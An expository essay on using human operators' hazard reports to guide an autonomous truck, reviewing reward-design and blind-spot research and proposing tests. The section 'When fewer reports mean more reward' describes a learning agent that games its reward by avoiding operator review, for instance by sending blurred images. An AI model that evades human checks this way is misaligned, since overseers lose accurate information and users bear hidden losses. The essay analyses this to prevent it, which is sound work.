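*Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds that people choose a reward using their own picture of what the robot can do, which may be badly wrong. In one example, a person believes that a button leads to the goal, so she chooses a reward that makes the robot press it. A reward that got the robot to its goal would look wrong to her, because in her picture of the task it would never produce the behaviour she expects. There may be no single reward that satisfies her expectations in both her picture and the robot's.

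Hazard reports are easier to fix than rewards, since the designer can tell the operator that the truck cannot detect sand. The screen could also show which obstacles the truck detects by itself. The wording of the button matters too, because "nothing to report" lets the operator leave out whatever she thinks the truck has already detected, while "firm enough to cross" makes her state a fact about the ground.

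In the logs, this fault looks like a low hit rate. But an operator with poor eyesight mostly misses faint patches, whereas this operator leaves out sand that is conspicuous in the photograph. So each time the vehicle bogs down on cleared ground, somebody should look at the photograph again and ask her what she saw.

### When fewer reports mean more reward

Suppose a designer writes a reward that subtracts 100 when the truck drives onto *reported* sand and nothing when it drives onto other open ground. If an operator had examined every stretch and made no mistakes, this would lead to the same choices as a penalty for the sand itself. But there is no penalty for driving onto ground that nobody has examined, so the truck always crosses it.

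This reward also gives the truck an incentive to avoid reports. If the truck asks the operator to examine the shortcut, there is a 0.125 chance that she will report sand and the truck will have to detour. Asking therefore lowers the truck's expected reward by 0.625, even if there is no penalty for the question, but it cuts the user's expected loss from 10 to 2.625. The truck never asks, so the user's expected loss is 7.375 higher than it would be if the truck did.

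A learning algorithm can do this without any intention to deceive, because actions that lead to fewer reports can score better. The truck might set off before the operator has finished, or prefer tracks outside the area she usually examines. If it chooses which images to send her, it might learn to send blurred ones.

The remedy is to penalize the hazard itself, so that the truck loses 100 for driving onto soft sand whether or not anyone reported it. Ground that nobody has examined then carries an expected penalty of 10. As the comparison of the penalty and belief designs showed, evidence that arrives before the choice can't raise the lowest expected loss, apart from any fee, so the truck has nothing to gain by avoiding reports. But if the software assigns too low a chance of sand to unexamined ground, the truck again gains by avoiding the operator.

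Managers can make the same mistake when they measure safety. If they count how often trucks enter reported hazards, the count falls when operators report fewer hazards, even if the trucks are no safer. Measuring recoveries per hundred crossings avoids this problem.

A designer can check for the problem in simulation by offering the truck two equally quick shortcuts, one examined and clear, the other unexamined. A truck penalized for the hazard expects to lose 2.3 on the first and 10 on the second, so it takes the first. A truck penalized for the report is indifferent between them. In real logs, the designer should compare the share of unexamined ground on the routes the truck chose with the share on the routes it rejected.

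### A hazard nobody listed

So far the truck has had a category for sand. But it might have no category for a crust of salt over a dry lake, and the reward for driving there would then be the same as for any other flat ground.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the conditions she had in mind. In their example, a designer expects only grass and dirt paths, and rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

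Their model assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she wrote, and $w^*$ is the set that expresses what she really wants. The path $\xi$ is one the robot would take in training if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes the terrain on that path. $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. Because the training environment has no lava, every possible weight for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about that weight, and it can work this out.

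If the robot planned with the average of the possible rewards, it would ignore this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible reward weights and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In their preliminary tests, picking the worst weights separately for each step was more robust than picking them once for the whole path.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the simpler version, the robot had an indicator for lava. In the harder one, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator. A robot using this cautious method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target than when the designer defined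 the reward on the raw measurements, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built on the same assumption about designers. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to a person's driving instead of a written reward. The person drove a simulated robot through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt and with no mud nearby. The software then calculated a probability for each of 64 possible rewards. It was designed to give a terrain the lowest possible weight if that terrain's weight was too uncertain, and the average weight otherwise.

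The robot then drove three test routes with mud, five times each. The table compares two versions of the method, which differ in their starting assumptions, with a standard method that ignores uncertainty.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in mud, standard method | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Time in mud, uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Time in mud, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |
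| Path length, standard method | 327 | 267 | 465 |
| Path length, uniform prior | 336 | 436 | 455 |
| Path length, informed prior | 343 | 431 | 493 |

On the second route, avoiding mud made the path about 60% longer. On the other two, the extra distance was small or absent.

Ellis and colleagues attribute the result to the robot's uncertainty about mud, but their figures show that this uncertainty never reached the cut-off for using the lowest weight, so the software always used the average. That average was low partly because the possible weights ran from −2 to 1. The result therefore supports considering many possible rewards, but it hardly tests the cautious rule of using the lowest weight when uncertainty is high. With a lower cut-off, the version with the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to choose grass over mud.

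Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't recognise will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. In the sand example, suppose that 2 of every 100 unfamiliar patches would stop the truck. The total penalty would be 200 for crossing all 100 patches and 500 for detouring around them, so always detouring adds an average of 3 per patch. Planning for the worst case makes sense when nobody can estimate the chance of danger, but once there are some records, the designer should use them to estimate that chance and plan with the estimate instead.

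Both methods also work only if the vehicle's data distinguish new ground from familiar ground. Lava gave different measurements from dirt, and the simulator labeled mud for Ellis's robot. If salt crust gives the same readings as firm clay, every possible reward function gives them the same value, and a cautious planner can't tell which to avoid. An operator can still report the crust using the "other" box. When the truck detects unfamiliar ground, asking her about it will often be more efficient than avoiding it.

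### Finding situations the vehicle cannot tell apart

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft have used human feedback to look for gaps in what an agent perceives. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car that trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On the road, it can't tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so it doesn't pull over. Several real situations can look the same to an agent, and the researchers call what it perceives a *blind spot* if its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them.

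Their method uses a person's behavior to label the agent's actions "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The person either drives while the agent compares her actions with its own, or watches the agent and corrects it. Situations that look the same to the agent may get many conflicting labels, because the person sees the ambulance and the agent doesn't. A single "unacceptable" label from a correction proves that there is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because the ambulance may not have come by yet.

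A majority vote over the labels would fail here. Matheson (2019) explains in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* that it would label a situation safe if the car had acted correctly nine times out of ten. The researchers instead used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates the true answers and the reliability of the labels together. A classifier then predicts blind spots in situations the agent hasn't met, and the agent asks for help when the classifier predicts one.

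They tested this on two video games with a simulated person. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, the agent couldn't perceive what the pipes were made of, and flying high near a low copper pipe carried a large penalty. With a lenient person, who objected only to serious mistakes, the results were:

| When the agent asked for help | Average reward | Share of moves on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
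| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| Model trained on corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Model trained on demonstrations, with the person reviewing every mismatch | −373.5 | 5% |

Learning from corrections removed more than half of the loss while the agent asked few questions, but learning from reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking. A good demonstrator stays away from danger, so the agent received no labels for the dangerous situations that its own behavior would lead it into.

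Sampling mattered at least as much in the other game, where the agent had to catch falling fruit. With a strict person and randomly chosen situations, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of blind spots it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was above 0.99. With demonstrations or corrections, the score was below 0.5. A truck's designer faces the same problem if all the evidence comes from routes that someone already considered safe.

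*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a partial fix for the problem with corrections. A person who corrects the agent early keeps it from reaching the worst situations, so those situations go unlabeled. The software therefore predicted where the agent would have gone and labeled those places "unacceptable" too. In both games, this brought the agent's reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

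The 2020 paper also shows how much a wrong prior can reduce an agent's reward. When the demonstrator chose acceptable actions instead of the best ones, the classifier became much better at ranking blind spots above safe situations. Yet the agent's reward in the fruit game fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because it underestimated how common blind spots were and asked for help on 15% of moves instead of 29%. When the researchers gave the software the true frequency of blind spots, the agent with the better ranking did far better.

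The person was always right in the first study, but *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gave the person blind spots too. In its driving game, the agent had never encountered ambulances and the person had never driven near trucks. The software learned which features the person used and the agent ignored, then handed control to whichever of the two was less likely to be blind. This did almost as well as the best possible hand-over. The method doesn't cover places where both are blind, such as soft sand under a crust that looks firm to both the truck and the operator.

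None of the three studies tested real people, and all of them assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. The 2019 paper gives the example of a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances, so the car could hand over control in those cases. A truck could not do this for sand if nothing it perceived indicated where the sand was.

The definition of a blind spot also needs adapting. If even one flat, open stretch is soft, all "flat, open ground" counts as a blind spot, and the truck would have to ask about all of it. A designer needs to know how likely such ground is to be soft. But the method could be useful before those probabilities are known, for finding hazards missing from the list. If drivers keep correcting the truck in situations that its sensors register as ordinary, someone should ask them why and add the answer to the list of hazard types.

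### False and malicious reports

Some people will knowingly send false reports, as one participant in the HARPS study did. A farmer tired of dust might report sand on a firm track past his house.

False reports of sand do limited damage in this example, because at worst they send the truck on the detour every time, at a cost of 5. False "clear" marks are more dangerous. Suppose somebody who knows the area takes 15 soft stretches that the operator didn't examine and marks them as clear. Of a thousand stretches, 540 are now marked clear, and 27 of those, exactly 5%, are soft. The cost per decision rises from 3.575 to 5.00, which wipes out the whole benefit of the operator's work. An operator who clicked through tiles without looking would need about 190 marks to do the same damage.

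It therefore makes sense to accept hazard reports from almost anyone, but "clear" marks only from operators whose hit rate the designer has measured. Operators should sign in, and the software should record who made each mark so that a designer can withdraw all of one source's marks at once.

The damage from false hazard reports is no longer limited if the detour isn't safe. A thief could report sand on every road but one and wait for the truck on that road. When reports from a single source close all but one route, the software should ask a second person before the truck sets off.

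When a truck detours around reported sand, the trip can't reveal whether the report was false, so somebody has to inspect a sample of the reported places, or at least check them in another photograph. A person who often sends false alarms may just be cautious, so the designer should look for a pattern, such as false reports that all lie along one track.

### A test procedure

The designer can begin testing with simulated choices that need no operator, such as the pair of equally quick shortcuts. The software should also pass a few fixed tests. With the usual numbers, a report of sand must give a probability of 0.64, the probability must return to 0.10 when the report expires, and a missing coverage mark must never count as "clear".

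The next step is to plant old photographs of known ground in the operator's queue. Fifty soft tiles and 450 firm ones would keep sand about as rare as it is in her normal work. If she finds 40 of the 50, her true hit rate is probably between 0.67 and 0.89, safely above 0.55. At her usual pay, the 500 tiles cost about 420, roughly as much as four recoveries. She should know that the queue contains test tiles but not which ones, and her instructions should be the same as usual. Otherwise the test won't catch an operator who leaves out what she thinks the truck can see.

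The designer then has to compare the posterior probabilities with the actual ground. Somebody has to test the stretches that the truck avoids by pushing a rod into the ground. If the software gives each of 50 reported stretches a 0.64 chance of sand, about 32 should turn out soft. If only 15 do, the designer should check the false-alarm rate, the position error and the age of the photographs before blaming the operator.

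The designer also inspects, in the same way, a random sample of the stretches the operator never examined. About 10 in 100 should be soft. If only 2 or 3 are, the operator is probably skipping ground that she can tell is safe, and the truck is wasting money on detours around it. If 20 are, something such as dust may be hiding the worst ground from her. A smaller sample of cleared stretches, chosen whether or not the truck has crossed them, would show whether her marks are as reliable away from the truck's usual routes.

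Finally, the designer compares the truck's performance with and without reports. Both versions must use the same prior and losses, because a version that ignored sand would be too easy to beat. The designer does not need a second vehicle, since the software can record what the version without reports would have done on each trip. In the sand example, that version always detours, for a known loss of 5.

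This comparison takes many decisions because large losses from a few bog-downs cause most of the variation. If the reports work as assumed, they reduce the average loss by 1.425 per decision, and the designer needs roughly 460 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If the operator's hit rate is only 0.5, the reports increase the average loss by 0.285 per decision. Detecting that harm from the totals alone would take about 27,000 decisions, during which the truck would bog down around 800 times. The 50 planted soft tiles would show much sooner that her hit rate was well below 0.8.
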